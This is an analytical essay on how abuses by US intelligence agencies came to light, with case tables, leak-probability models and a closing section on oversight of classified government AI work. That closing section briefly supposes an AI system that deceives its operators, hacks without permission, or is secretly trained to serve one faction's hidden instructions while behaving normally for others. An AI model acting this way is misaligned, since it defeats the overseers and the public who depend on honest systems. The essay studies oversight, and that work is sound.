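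To test the theory, Johnson examined ten shocks since the CIA was created in 1947. For each one, he compared the amount of press coverage, mainly in the *New York Times*, with how vigorously officials responded. Light coverage usually went with weak oversight, moderate coverage with moderate oversight, and heavy coverage with intense oversight.

Johnson chose the cases he thought most important and acknowledged that others might choose differently. He included the CIA's connection to Watergate, though he considered it the weakest entry, because it had at first looked like a serious scandal. He left out the CIA's harsh interrogations, which he admitted could have qualified.

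Ten hand-picked cases are weak evidence, and at least four of them were intelligence failures or failed operations, not abuses: the surprise of the Korean War, the Bay of Pigs invasion, the September 11 attacks and the false claims about Iraq's weapons. It is also unclear whether heavy coverage led to intense oversight. Hearings make news, so the oversight may have produced some of the coverage. A grave scandal would probably attract both reporters and legislators even if neither influenced the other.

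A list of shocks also leaves out any abuse that a committee found and stopped quietly. The study can therefore suggest what makes Congress act after a shock, but not how often routine oversight succeeds. The link between news coverage and congressional action also has exceptions. Snowden's leaks were on front pages for months, yet according to Slick, Johnson considered the legislative response modest.

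Evidence outside Johnson's list supports the general pattern. The NSA historian writes that before the 1970s Congress paid close attention to the agency mainly after sensational events, such as the defection of two employees in 1960 and North Korea's capture of a Navy spy ship, the *Pueblo*, in 1968. Those events did not improve Americans' privacy. After the defections, the House Un-American Activities Committee pressed the NSA to take extraordinary measures against disloyal staff. The Church Committee later cited that pressure as one reason the agency's security office had taken steps of doubtful legality.

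## Did formal oversight rarely find abuses first?

Of the 18 abuses examined so far, formal oversight was the first to learn of 12 but the first to tell the public about only two.

### The eighteen cases

The table lists the abuses in the order they began. "Told" means that the overseers learned of the abuse from officials rather than finding it themselves. Each lag is the difference between two calendar years, so it can be off by almost a year.

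| Abuse | Start | First discovery | Public disclosure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK telegrams | 1945 | 1975, Church Committee | 1975, Church Committee | 30 |
| CIA funding of students | 1952 | 1966, insider | 1967, journalism | 15 |
| CIA mail opening | 1953 | 1960, inspector general | 1974, journalism | 21 |
| MKUltra drug tests | 1953 | 1953, inspector general | 1975, presidential commission | 22 |
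| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971, burglary | 1973, lawsuit | 17 |
| CIA assassination plots | 1960 | By 1967, inspector general | 1975, Church Committee | 15 |
| Army surveillance of civilians | 1966 | Late 1960s, insider | 1970, leak | 4 |
| Operation CHAOS | 1967 | 1972, inspector general | 1974, journalism | 7 |
| MINARET watch lists | 1967 | 1973, criminal case | 1975, Church Committee | 8 |
| Secret arms sales to Iran | 1985 | 1986, journalism | 1986, journalism | 1 |
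| NSA warrantless wiretapping | 2001 | 2001, committee leaders (told) | 2005, journalism | 4 |
| NSA bulk phone records | 2001 | 2001, committee leaders (told) | 2013, leak | 12 |
| CIA secret prisons | 2002 | 2002, inspector general (told) | 2005, journalism | 3 |
| Unapproved CIA interrogation methods | 2002 | 2003, inspector general (told) | 2009, lawsuit | 7 |
| FBI exigent letters | 2003 | 2006, inspector general | 2007, inspector general | 4 |
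| NSA alert list | 2006 | 2009, compliance lawyers | 2013, lawsuit | 7 |
| Domestic messages under Section 702 | 2008 | 2011, surveillance court (told) | 2013, lawsuit | 5 |
| Improper FBI searches | 2017 | By 2019, compliance lawyers | 2019, surveillance court | 2 |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. CBS's February 1975 report on assassinations named no victims, so the table lists that case under the Church Committee, which published the details later that year. Someone who finds the CBS report specific enough would list it under journalism instead.

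Mail opening takes up one row, but the Church Committee counted twelve mail-opening programs, run by the CIA and the FBI between 1940 and 1973, in its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). Hersh's article covered only the CIA's programs. Giving each program its own row would probably add several cases to the official inquiries' total.

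MINARET's start date is also uncertain. Army intelligence officer Major Dave Owen, whose article is the subject of the Federation of American Scientists' *NSA Surveillance and the Failure of Intelligence Oversight*, dates the program from 1960, which would make the lag 15 years.

The table has no separate row for the FBI's letter to Martin Luther King Jr. because the letter belonged to the same effort to disrupt political movements as COINTELPRO. It also omits the DEA's phone database because the court that exposed the database did not rule on whether it was lawful. Including it would add one more disclosure by lawsuit, with a lag of 23 years.

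### How the rule changes the answer

The next table shows the totals under each rule. The official inquiries are the Church Committee and the Rockefeller Commission. The last column covers journalists, litigants, burglars and insiders.

| What is counted | Cases | Formal oversight | Official inquiries | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure, all cases | 18 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| First discovery, all cases | 18 | 12 | 1 | 5 |
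| Public disclosure, abuses begun after 1978 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| First discovery, abuses begun after 1978 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Formal oversight therefore accounts for 11 percent of public disclosures and 67 percent of first discoveries. For abuses that began after 1978, it accounts for 22 and 89 percent.

Of the 12 abuses that formal overseers discovered first, modern overseers found only three by their own checking: the exigent letters, the alert list and the FBI's improper searches. All three were violations of rules inside programs the overseers already knew about. In five other cases, officials told the overseers. The CIA's own inspector general found the remaining four, in the years when his reports stayed inside the agency.

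The low figure for disclosure can be challenged too. Counting the two official inquiries as formal oversight would raise it from two to six. Also crediting the surveillance court with the two rulings that the government released in 2013 would raise it to eight, still fewer than half.

The median lag is seven years, and using the earlier date for MINARET or including the DEA database does not change it. The median is 15 years for the nine abuses that began before 1978 and four years for the nine that began later. Some of that improvement is probably an illusion, because the recent cases include only abuses that came out quickly. An abuse that began in 2015 and stays hidden for as long as SHAMROCK did will not come out until 2045.

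### The argument against relying on oversight

The case against relying on formal oversight has three premises:

1. Most major abuses reached the public through people outside formal oversight.
2. In those cases the overseers either had not known of the abuse, or had known and stayed silent.
3. The official inquiries that followed depended on the exposure.

The conclusion that formal oversight cannot be relied on to find abuses first doesn't follow from the first premise alone, because an overseer can find an abuse years before anyone publishes it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the second premise.

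### Who told the public

The table supports the first premise, but it omits abuses that overseers quietly stopped, which makes oversight look less effective than it was. It also omits abuses that are still secret, which makes every channel look more effective than it was.

This objection doesn't affect the premise, which is only about abuses that reached the public, but the conclusion is more vulnerable. If overseers quietly stopped 200 serious abuses in the same period, the 12 that outsiders revealed would be a small share of the total. Overseers do receive reports of violations that the public never sees, including the FBI's incomplete reports on its national security letters.

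The investigations of 1975 give a rough idea of how much outsiders miss. By the end of 1974, journalists, a litigant and a leaker had exposed five of the nine early abuses in the table. Investigators with unusual access then searched the agencies' records and revealed the other four within a year. Outsiders had evidently exposed little more than half of what a determined search could find. Economists have estimated hidden corporate fraud in a similar way, using what emerged when a group of companies suddenly came under much closer scrutiny. Nine cases are too few for a reliable estimate, however, and the investigators surely missed some abuses themselves.

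Famous cases also favor the press, because people remember Hersh and Snowden but few remember the auditors who found the exigent letters. The choice of cases can change the totals a great deal. Without the exigent letters, the alert list, the Section 702 messages and the FBI searches, formal oversight would have disclosed none of the remaining 14 abuses. With ten more cases like the FBI searches, it would have disclosed 12 of 28.

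Most compliance failures are minor, so the premise could be limited to major abuses. The number of people affected is a fairer measure of what counts as major than newspaper coverage, which would make the argument circular. By that measure, the record is mixed. Formal oversight did not disclose SHAMROCK or the bulk collection of phone records, which affected very large numbers of Americans, but it did disclose the FBI's improper searches, which numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

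Half the cases also began before Congress built the modern oversight system, so it would be unfair to judge today's committees by what their predecessors missed. Slick thinks the American system is now "more diverse, redundant, and intrusive than exists anywhere else in the world".

This objection is strong for first discovery, which formal oversight made in four of the nine older cases and eight of the nine newer ones. It is much weaker for public disclosure, which formal oversight made in none of the older cases and two of the newer ones. Insiders can also overestimate the modern system. In late 2012 Owen, an intelligence officer, wrote that oversight had given the NSA a culture "extremely adverse" to anything that might look like collecting on Americans. Snowden's documents appeared the following June. The Federation of American Scientists called Owen's claim "disingenuous or uninformed".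 If he was uninformed, even someone inside the intelligence community could not tell how well oversight was working.

### What the overseers knew

Outsiders exposed 12 of the abuses. As far as the evidence shows, overseers had not known about four of those: the student subsidies, COINTELPRO, the Army's surveillance and the arms sales to Iran. They had known about the other eight for a median of four years before the public found out.

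The word "silent" in the second premise is too harsh for some of the eight cases. It would be more accurate to say that overseers did not tell the public. Overseers who learn classified facts usually have no right to publish them, and in about half of these cases, including CHAOS and the interrogations, they acted in private. But the mail opening, the secret prisons, the wiretapping and the bulk collection of phone records all continued for years after an overseer learned of them.

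The second premise also leaves out deterrence. An official may drop an illegal plan because he expects Congress to ask about it, and then there is no abuse to count. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart writes that intelligence officials call this "the threat of the green felt table". She says such oversight can be potent but "looks like no oversight at all" from outside.

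Deterrence only works if officials expect difficult questions, and Zegart found several reasons to doubt that they do:

- The House intelligence committee held 23 hearings in 2005, including the closed ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104.
- Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate intelligence committee considered an average of six bills a year, against 118 for the Foreign Relations Committee.
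- In the Congress that sat in 2009 and 2010, only two of the 535 members had ever worked for an intelligence agency.
- Members of the Senate committee long had to leave after eight years. Bob Graham, its former chairman, said that learning the basics used up half of that time.

Zegart acknowledges that counts of hearings and bills are a crude measure, because they leave out the calls and emails through which staff do much of their work. But nearly all of the more than 80 intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff she interviewed thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

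The older cases offer some direct evidence of deterrence, because fear of exposure helped end COINTELPRO, MINARET and SHAMROCK. But the committees that were supposed to supervise these programs were not what officials feared most. Those committees were weak at the time, so the cases are little evidence of how much officials fear today's committees.

Johnson estimates that between 1975 and 2003, Congress spent about three years on intense investigations prompted by scandals or failures and relied on routine monitoring the rest of the time. A lack of routine work therefore doesn't explain the committees' record, though the monitoring often depended on a few motivated members. In the table, no congressional committee found an abuse that began after 1978 before someone told the committee about it or the press reported it. The committees may have stopped other abuses in private.

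### Whether the inquiries needed the exposure

The third premise is right that news stories prompted most of the big inquiries, including the Rockefeller Commission, the Church Committee, the Justice Department's review of COINTELPRO and the Senate's study of CIA interrogations.

A newspaper story alone was not enough. Langston (2015), in *Rediscovering Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, points out that Democrats held both chambers in 1975 and were eager to challenge a Republican president after Watergate. The White House also feared that a fight over documents would end with judges defining Congress's power to demand them, so it was more willing to cooperate. Under different political conditions, Hersh's article might have led to only a few hearings.

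Once an inquiry begins, it can find things that no outsider has exposed. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Time of Investigations Part 1*, the Church Committee initially planned to investigate only the CIA, and added the NSA after its staff found references to SHAMROCK in a document search. Snider, however, remembered being assigned to the NSA before he had any leads. In both accounts, the lead came from the government's own papers. The inspector general's audit that uncovered the exigent letters began without a scandal, because Congress ordered it.

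Defenders of oversight also point to how overseers respond after an abuse comes out. Manosevitz (2018), a CIA analyst, reviewed Johnson's book *Spy Watching* for the agency's journal. He argued that Iran-Contra and the bulk collection of phone records show "how oversight works well", because overseers had since dealt with both. He also cited surveillance court opinions that were highly critical of the agencies.

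Unlike reporters, formal overseers can make an agency stop what it is doing, question its staff under oath or change the law. Official inquiries also supplied most of what the public knows about MKUltra, SHAMROCK and the CIA's interrogations. But a remedy that arrives 12 years after an abuse began is poor evidence that overseers would have acted without the leak. The public could read the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's two most critical rulings on the NSA only after Snowden's disclosures.

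Formal overseers often learn of abuses first, usually because someone tells them, so the claim that they rarely do is too broad. They have not reliably found whole programs that officials wanted to hide, and they have seldom told the public what they knew.

### Who detects corporate fraud

Nobody has a complete list of intelligence abuses, but researchers have better data on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *Journal of Finance*, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

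The researchers built their sample from shareholder lawsuits. Law firms sue almost automatically when a company's share price drops sharply, so the researchers thought the sample was unlikely to omit an important fraud that had been exposed. They removed suits that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million. The remaining frauds are only alleged, because all the cases ended without a verdict.

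For each case, the researchers read about 800 news items to find out who first forced the fraud into the open, which could be someone other than the person the press called the whistleblower. For example, they credited the Enron scandal to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee famous for warning about it. So their measure is closer to who first made a fraud public than to who first discovered it.

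The companies themselves brought about a third of the frauds to light. The researchers set those aside and looked at who had exposed the rest:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

Auditors and the SEC, the securities regulator, have the clearest duty to catch fraud, but together they exposed less than a fifth of these cases. Adding industry regulators, officials whose main job is something else, such as drug safety, raises the share to about 30 percent. Formal oversight disclosed 11 percent of the intelligence abuses, but with only 18 cases, the difference from the fraud figures could easily be chance.

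The fraud study also bears on the objection about famous cases, because the media's share rose from 13 to 24 percent when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements. The auditors' share fell to 7 percent. A bigger scandal does more for a reporter's career. If the same is true of intelligence reporting, the press exposes a larger share of major abuses than of minor ones, and a list of famous cases would exaggerate its role in exposing the minor ones.

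Some of the other findings probably apply to secret agencies. Employees expose fraud because they come across it in their ordinary work, as Pyle did with the Army's surveillance. Most of the frauds that companies revealed themselves came out after a change of managers or during a financial crisis. The CIA's family jewels and Goldsmith's review of the NSA program similarly followed the arrival of a new official with no stake in defending his predecessors' actions. Of the corporate fraud cases with a named employee, 82 percent involved a claim that the person had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different work.

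Official watchdogs can improve, too. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, new standards gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and the share of cases they exposed rose from 6 to 24 percent. A new law protecting employees who reported fraud showed no similar effect.

Other findings don't carry over to secret programs. Short sellers and financial analysts together exposed more than a quarter of the frauds, often by studying public accounts. A secret program publishes no accounts, and nobody can profit by betting against it. Financial rewards also encourage employees to report fraud. Someone who reports fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. An NSA analyst who reports illegal surveillance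 gets no such reward, because the government recovers no money.

A secret agency has no investors reading public accounts, so exposing its abuses depends more on employees, reporters and officials with access. The fraud data cannot show how well those groups would make up for the lack of investors.

### Evidence that would settle more

The most useful missing evidence is a random sample of files from inspectors general and the president's Intelligence Oversight Board, to which agencies report possible violations. For each file, researchers could record who noticed the problem, how long it had lasted, whether anyone stopped it and whether it became public. The argument against relying on overseers would be much weaker if the sample contained many serious abuses they had stopped, and stronger if it contained mostly typing errors and late paperwork.

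Declassified files would not be enough, because officials chose which ones to release. It would be better to sample from the complete index and have archivists with clearances read the files and publish only the totals. The sample would still omit abuses that nobody reported and records that were destroyed, such as the MKUltra files Gottlieb destroyed.

Researchers could estimate the number of unreported abuses by comparing the files with a separate list of abuses that outsiders had exposed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If the files contain *A* serious abuses, the outsiders' list contains *B*, and *C* appear in both, the estimated total is *A* × *B* ÷ *C*. Suppose the files held 60 abuses and outsiders had exposed nine, six of which were also in the files. The estimated total would be 90. The two sources together would contain 63, so about 27 abuses would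 be in neither.

The formula assumes that an abuse in the files is as likely to come out as one that isn't. But an abuse that overseers have written about is probably more likely to leak, because more people know about it. That would put too many cases on both lists and make the estimate of hidden abuses too low.

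## Why some secret programs stayed hidden for decades

The public learned of the secret arms sales to Iran about a year after they began, but did not learn of SHAMROCK for 30 years. Officials tried hard to hide both. The difference came partly from luck and partly from who had to know each secret and how much they knew.

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) distinguishes government secrets by how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they find out. A secret is deep when a small group of similar officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something. It is shallow when the public knows that the government is withholding particular information. SHAMROCK was deep, and the Senate's investigators at first had no idea what to ask. The bulk collection of phone records became a little shallower in 2011, when Senator Wyden warned that the government had a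 secret interpretation of the Patriot Act. The *New York Times* then knew enough to sue for the interpretation that year, but it lost.

### What made discovery easier or harder

The number of people who knew about a program mattered less than one might expect. The Army used nearly 1,000 investigators to watch civilians, and an insider exposed the surveillance within about four years. The FBI also needed many agents to carry out COINTELPRO's 2,370 actions, but apparently none of them exposed it in 15 years.

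Secrecy also depended on how finely officials divided knowledge of a program. Many NSA employees had heard of SHAMROCK, but only one manager at a time was responsible for it. The rest had little reason to think about where the telegrams came from.

Officials can tell many people about a program and still leave out the ones most likely to object. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, explained the warrantless surveillance program to 80 or 90 of his staff soon after President Bush authorized it in October 2001. By January 2007 the agency had briefed 3,000 people, according to emptywheel's *Working Thread, NSA IG Report* (2013), a blogger's notes on a draft report by the NSA's inspector general. The *New York Times* had revealed the program a year earlier, so presumably fewer people knew while it was secret. The inspector general learned of it late because Bush would not let anyone brief him sooner,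 according to the agency's general counsel in a passage that emptywheel quotes from the draft.

Outsiders often need written records to prove anything. The burglars who broke into the FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, found evidence because agents wrote so much down. The managers of MKUltra kept much of what they knew off paper and later destroyed their files.

An agency that depends on outsiders to run a secret program loses some control over who knows about it. Iranian opponents of the arms sales apparently tipped off the magazine that exposed the deals. Companies can be more discreet, since exposure embarrasses them too. The telegraph companies kept quiet about SHAMROCK for three decades. But companies may reconsider their cooperation once a secret is out. According to Sanchez, who wrote about the program for the technology site Ars Technica, phone company lawyers apparently decided after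 the 2005 *New York Times* article that the president's permission was no longer enough and wanted a court order.

Victims can raise the alarm only if they notice the abuse. The activists in Philadelphia could see FBI agents following them, but people whose letters the CIA had opened and resealed usually couldn't tell.

Finally, employees who think a program is legitimate have no reason to expose it. Hayden told his staff that they would do exactly what the president had authorized and nothing more, which must have reassured many of them. Thomas Tamm, by contrast, called a reporter after a supervisor told him she assumed the program was illegal.

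Eighteen cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since several conditions usually occur together. Any program that met every condition for staying hidden may still be hidden, and so missing from these cases.

### A simple model

A formula can show how much the number of insiders might matter. Suppose each of *N* insiders has the same probability *p* of exposing a program in any given year, and that no insider's decision affects anyone else's. One insider stays silent for a year with probability 1 − *p*. All of them stay silent for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*), so the chance of exposure within *t* years is:

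1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*)

Assume that *p*, the chance that any one insider exposes the program in a given year, is 1 in 10,000. Over five years, the chance of exposure would be about 78 percent for a program with 3,000 insiders, 14 percent for one with 300 and 1.5 percent for one with 30.

The chance of exposure in this formula depends only on the product of *N* and *t*. A program with 100 insiders that runs for 30 years has the same chance of exposure, about 26 percent, as one with 3,000 insiders that runs for one year. If only 30 people had understood what SHAMROCK was, the chance that one of them would expose it in 30 years would have been about 9 percent, and its long secrecy would need no special explanation.

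### Grimes's estimates

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (*PLOS ONE*, 2016), the physicist David Grimes tried to estimate *p* from real cases. He wanted to show that certain popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would require too many people to keep quiet.

He used three secrets that had come out. Snowden revealed the first, PRISM, an NSA program that obtains messages from American internet companies. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin from them after doctors knew it was a cure. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic methods, which Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist there, exposed in the 1990s.

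Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each secret came out. He then calculated the lowest *p* consistent with that assumption.

| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 245,000 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest, and the assumed value of 1 in 10,000 lies between them. The next table shows the chance of exposure within five years for each of these three values, calculated with the simple formula.

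| Insiders | Grimes's lowest *p* | 1 in 10,000 | Grimes's highest *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6% | 78% | 97% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 14% | 31% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Exposure by an insider is unlikely in every column for a program of 30 people, but the estimates for a program of 3,000 range too widely to say how likely it is.

Grimes used a slightly different formula, which caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people know. The two formulas give nearly the same results for a few thousand insiders but diverge for very large groups. With NASA's 411,000 employees of 1965 and his lowest *p*, Grimes calculated that a faked moon landing would have a 95 percent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. The simple formula gives less than two years.

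Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". That conclusion depends on his threshold for untenable, a 5 percent chance of exposure, which a group of about 1,250 people would reach in ten years. Under his formula and his lowest *p*, a group of 1,000 would have an even chance of keeping its secret for about 170 years.

### Criticisms of the estimates

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) objects that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of the people who knew the secret. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. For Tuskegee, he used the present-day officer corps of the whole Public Health Service, though a much smaller division had run the study.

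Grimes inflated these numbers on purpose. Assuming that more people kept a secret lowers the estimate of *p*, and he wanted to err in favor of conspiracies staying hidden. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the same calculation would give a *p* of about 1 in 2,400. But he then assumed that everyone at NASA would know about a faked landing, while Hagen thinks a few hundred people might have been enough. An estimate of leaks per employee applies to another institution only if a similar share of its staff know the secret, and in a tightly compartmented program that share is tiny.

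Grimes also used only secrets that came out, which probably makes his estimates of *p* too high. He acknowledged the possible bias but thought his generous headcounts outweighed it. Nobody can check this without knowing how many secrets have stayed hidden. He also counted the Tuskegee study only from 1947, because he considered it ethical until penicillin became available. Hagen replied that the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers the Tuskegee estimate to about 1 in 380,000.

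The original paper also contained a mathematical error. In some of its graphs, the cumulative chance of exposure rose and then fell as conspirators died. Robbins (2017) pointed out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that this is impossible, because an exposed conspiracy cannot become secret again. Grimes fixed the equation five weeks after publication, in *Correction* (2016). His main results did not change, because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

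We would learn little about small groups even from a correct version of this argument. Ross argued in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that no argument of this type can rule out a conspiracy that starts small and never needs new members.

### Where the model fails

Grimes acknowledged that his model left out insiders' motives and interactions. Employees who see that their colleagues are untroubled, for example, may decide that nothing is wrong. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the whole staff considers a program legitimate and will never expose it, and that otherwise each insider has a *p* of 1 in 5,000. The average *p* is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that any of 3,000 insiders exposes the program within five years falls from 78 percent to just under 50 percent. For 30 insiders, the chance hardly changes. Shared loyalty therefore protects large programs most, which may help explain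 why COINTELPRO stayed hidden.

Internal inquiries can also lead to leaks. The CIA's 1973 order to report past misconduct got employees talking, and some of what they said reached the reporter Seymour Hersh.

Most insiders know only a fragment of the program they work on. If 3,000 people work on a program but only 30 know enough to recognize it as illegal, 30 is the better number to use in the formula. Thirty may be too low when a reporter is collecting fragments, as Hersh did, but he first had to suspect that they were connected.

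Someone can also disclose a secret without being believed. Grimes assumed that any leak would end a conspiracy, but Hagen points out that Mark Klein's account of the room at AT&T did not make the NSA's surveillance an acknowledged fact in 2006. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals, and Peter Buxtun, a Public Health Service employee, objected repeatedly before the story came out in 1972. A group of Black professionals had also sent an editorial about the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing happened. If the public ignores nine disclosures out of ten, a program with 3,000 insiders is only as likely to be exposed as Grimes's formula predicts for one with 300.

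The model also leaves out outsiders. Burglars, litigants and a foreign army exposed some of the programs described here, so a program can become public even if *p* is zero.

### Monitoring since Snowden

Agencies can lower *p* by watching their employees. In October 2011, after Chelsea Manning's disclosures, President Obama ordered tighter controls on classified networks, including limits on thumb drives and other removable media. National standards issued the next year required agencies to monitor what users did on those networks. But when Snowden leaked its files, the NSA had reportedly not yet installed its newest monitoring software at the Hawaii site where he worked. A panel that Obama appointed after the leaks called the work on removable media "at best uneven and far too slow".

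The NSA then began to require two people for some tasks that system administrators like Snowden had done alone. The Defense Department had repeated background checks every five or ten years. It replaced these with automatic checks of criminal, financial and other records, which covered all of its clearance holders by late 2021. In 2025 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security gave employees polygraph tests to look for leakers.

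The case for monitoring employees is that the law deters few leakers. Sales's 2015 essay *Can Technology Prevent Leaks?* cites an estimate that prosecutors indict fewer than 0.3 percent of them. It recommends giving analysts only the documents they need for their current task and keeping logs that nobody can alter. Software could also flag employees who open unusually many files, work at odd hours or read about subjects outside their job.

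Such logs do help investigators find a leaker afterwards. In 2017 someone sent *The Intercept* an NSA report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The NSA's records showed that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed *The Intercept* from her work computer. The FBI arrested her two days before the story appeared.

Prevention has been less reliable. Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Air National Guard, shared classified documents in an online chat group for months before his arrest in April 2023. His supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job, but they left his access in place.

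There is little public evidence on whether monitoring has reduced leaks overall. Agencies reported an average of 39 suspected leaks a year to the Justice Department from 2009 to 2016, and 104 a year in 2017 and 2018. The increase could reflect more leaks, better detection or more eagerness to report them. Employees who wanted to expose an abuse but decided not to are even harder to count. Only one of the 18 abuses began after 2013, and compliance lawyers found it. Monitoring may have silenced leakers, but there may also have been fewer abuses, or the newer ones may not have come out yet. In the formula, halving *p* would cut the five-year chance of exposure with 3,000 insiders from 78 to 53 percent, but nobody knows whether monitoring has had an effect of that size.

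Monitoring technology probably has an uneven effect on leaks. Sales expects it to stop junior employees from copying documents, but not senior officials from talking to reporters. He concedes that this could sharply reduce whistleblowing by junior employees, because a reporter may believe a senior official's word but will want documents from an unknown employee. Software that monitors files would have missed Tamm, who had no documents about the program to copy, but it might well have caught Snowden before he could give reporters the Verizon order.

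## Whether the same channels would work in a classified AI effort

Monitoring software tracks people with access to a program. A classified AI effort could also need fewer of these people, because AI systems can now do some of their work. Whether anyone would be left to expose an abuse depends partly on what the government is doing with AI, and outsiders know only some of that.

### What outsiders know

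Most of the known work puts companies' AI models on government networks. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which build some of the most capable ("frontier") models. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, says the deals cover prototypes for everything from logistics to "warfighting".

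On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on networks that carry secret and more tightly restricted information. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). That wording lets the government's own lawyers set the limits, and one lawyer's secret opinions were enough to justify the NSA's wiretapping after 2001. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the department would use the tools.

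More detail has come out about one use. Analysts ran Claude, Anthropic's model, inside the Maven Smart System, which organizes satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. They fed this material to AI models to identify targets and draft summaries for their superiors. Former officials and contractors described the system anonymously to the BBC. Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic* retells the BBC's reporting.

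Anthropic is missing from the May agreements because in February it refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reported in June that the NSA had kept working with Anthropic during the dispute. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

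The government has not announced a secret project to train its own frontier model. It presumably wouldn't announce one, so its silence is weak evidence about whether one exists.

### Who runs the work and who oversees it

The NSA has a central role in the government's testing of new AI models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Officials test a model's hacking ability against a classified standard, and the NSA's director decides whether the model meets it. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

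Three days after the order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set out a policy to speed up the adoption of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government, the memorandum prohibits using AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or ideological bias, and keeps commanders and agency heads responsible. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, calls the memorandum's references to constitutional rights "lip service".

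In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) describes it as a task force, not a research laboratory. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its charter also covers how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

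That review could make incidents easier to detect. But Clayton would be judging agencies he already oversees, and he has described his main task as keeping the United States ahead. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. As quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's founding memorandum addresses misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations, and individuals or companies that break the law, but does not mention misuse by American agencies.

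Formal oversight otherwise falls to the bodies that oversee any secret program, mainly inspectors general and the intelligence and armed services committees. The June order did little to help them. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.

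### What the misconduct might be

Unlawful surveillance is the most familiar danger. An AI system could read far more messages than the analysts who read SHAMROCK's telegrams, and keep a file on everyone mentioned in them.

Officials or a contractor might also conceal a safety failure, such as a system that deceives its operators or breaks into computers without permission. An intelligence agency that hid a significant failure from the congressional committees would violate its legal duty to keep them informed. But a company that hid the same failure from a voluntary testing program might break no law, so the concealment might not meet the definition of an abuse used here.

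The third possibility is a system that secretly serves one faction. Its developers could train it to follow one official's hidden instructions, or to look for damaging information about his opponents and overlook his allies. A handful of people might be able to do this, and the system could behave normally for everyone else. None of the 18 abuses was of this kind.

Surveillance has a victim from the start, even if he doesn't know he is a target, but a concealed safety failure in an AI system may have no victim until the system does damage. A hidden loyalty may leave no trace until someone uses it.

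### The case for pessimism

The argument that the old channels would fail has four premises:

1. Past abuses came out because they involved many insiders, written records and outside participants.
2. AI can do much of the work that once required those people.
3. Secrecy rules keep out reporters and plaintiffs.
4. The overseers who do get access lack the expertise to understand what they see.

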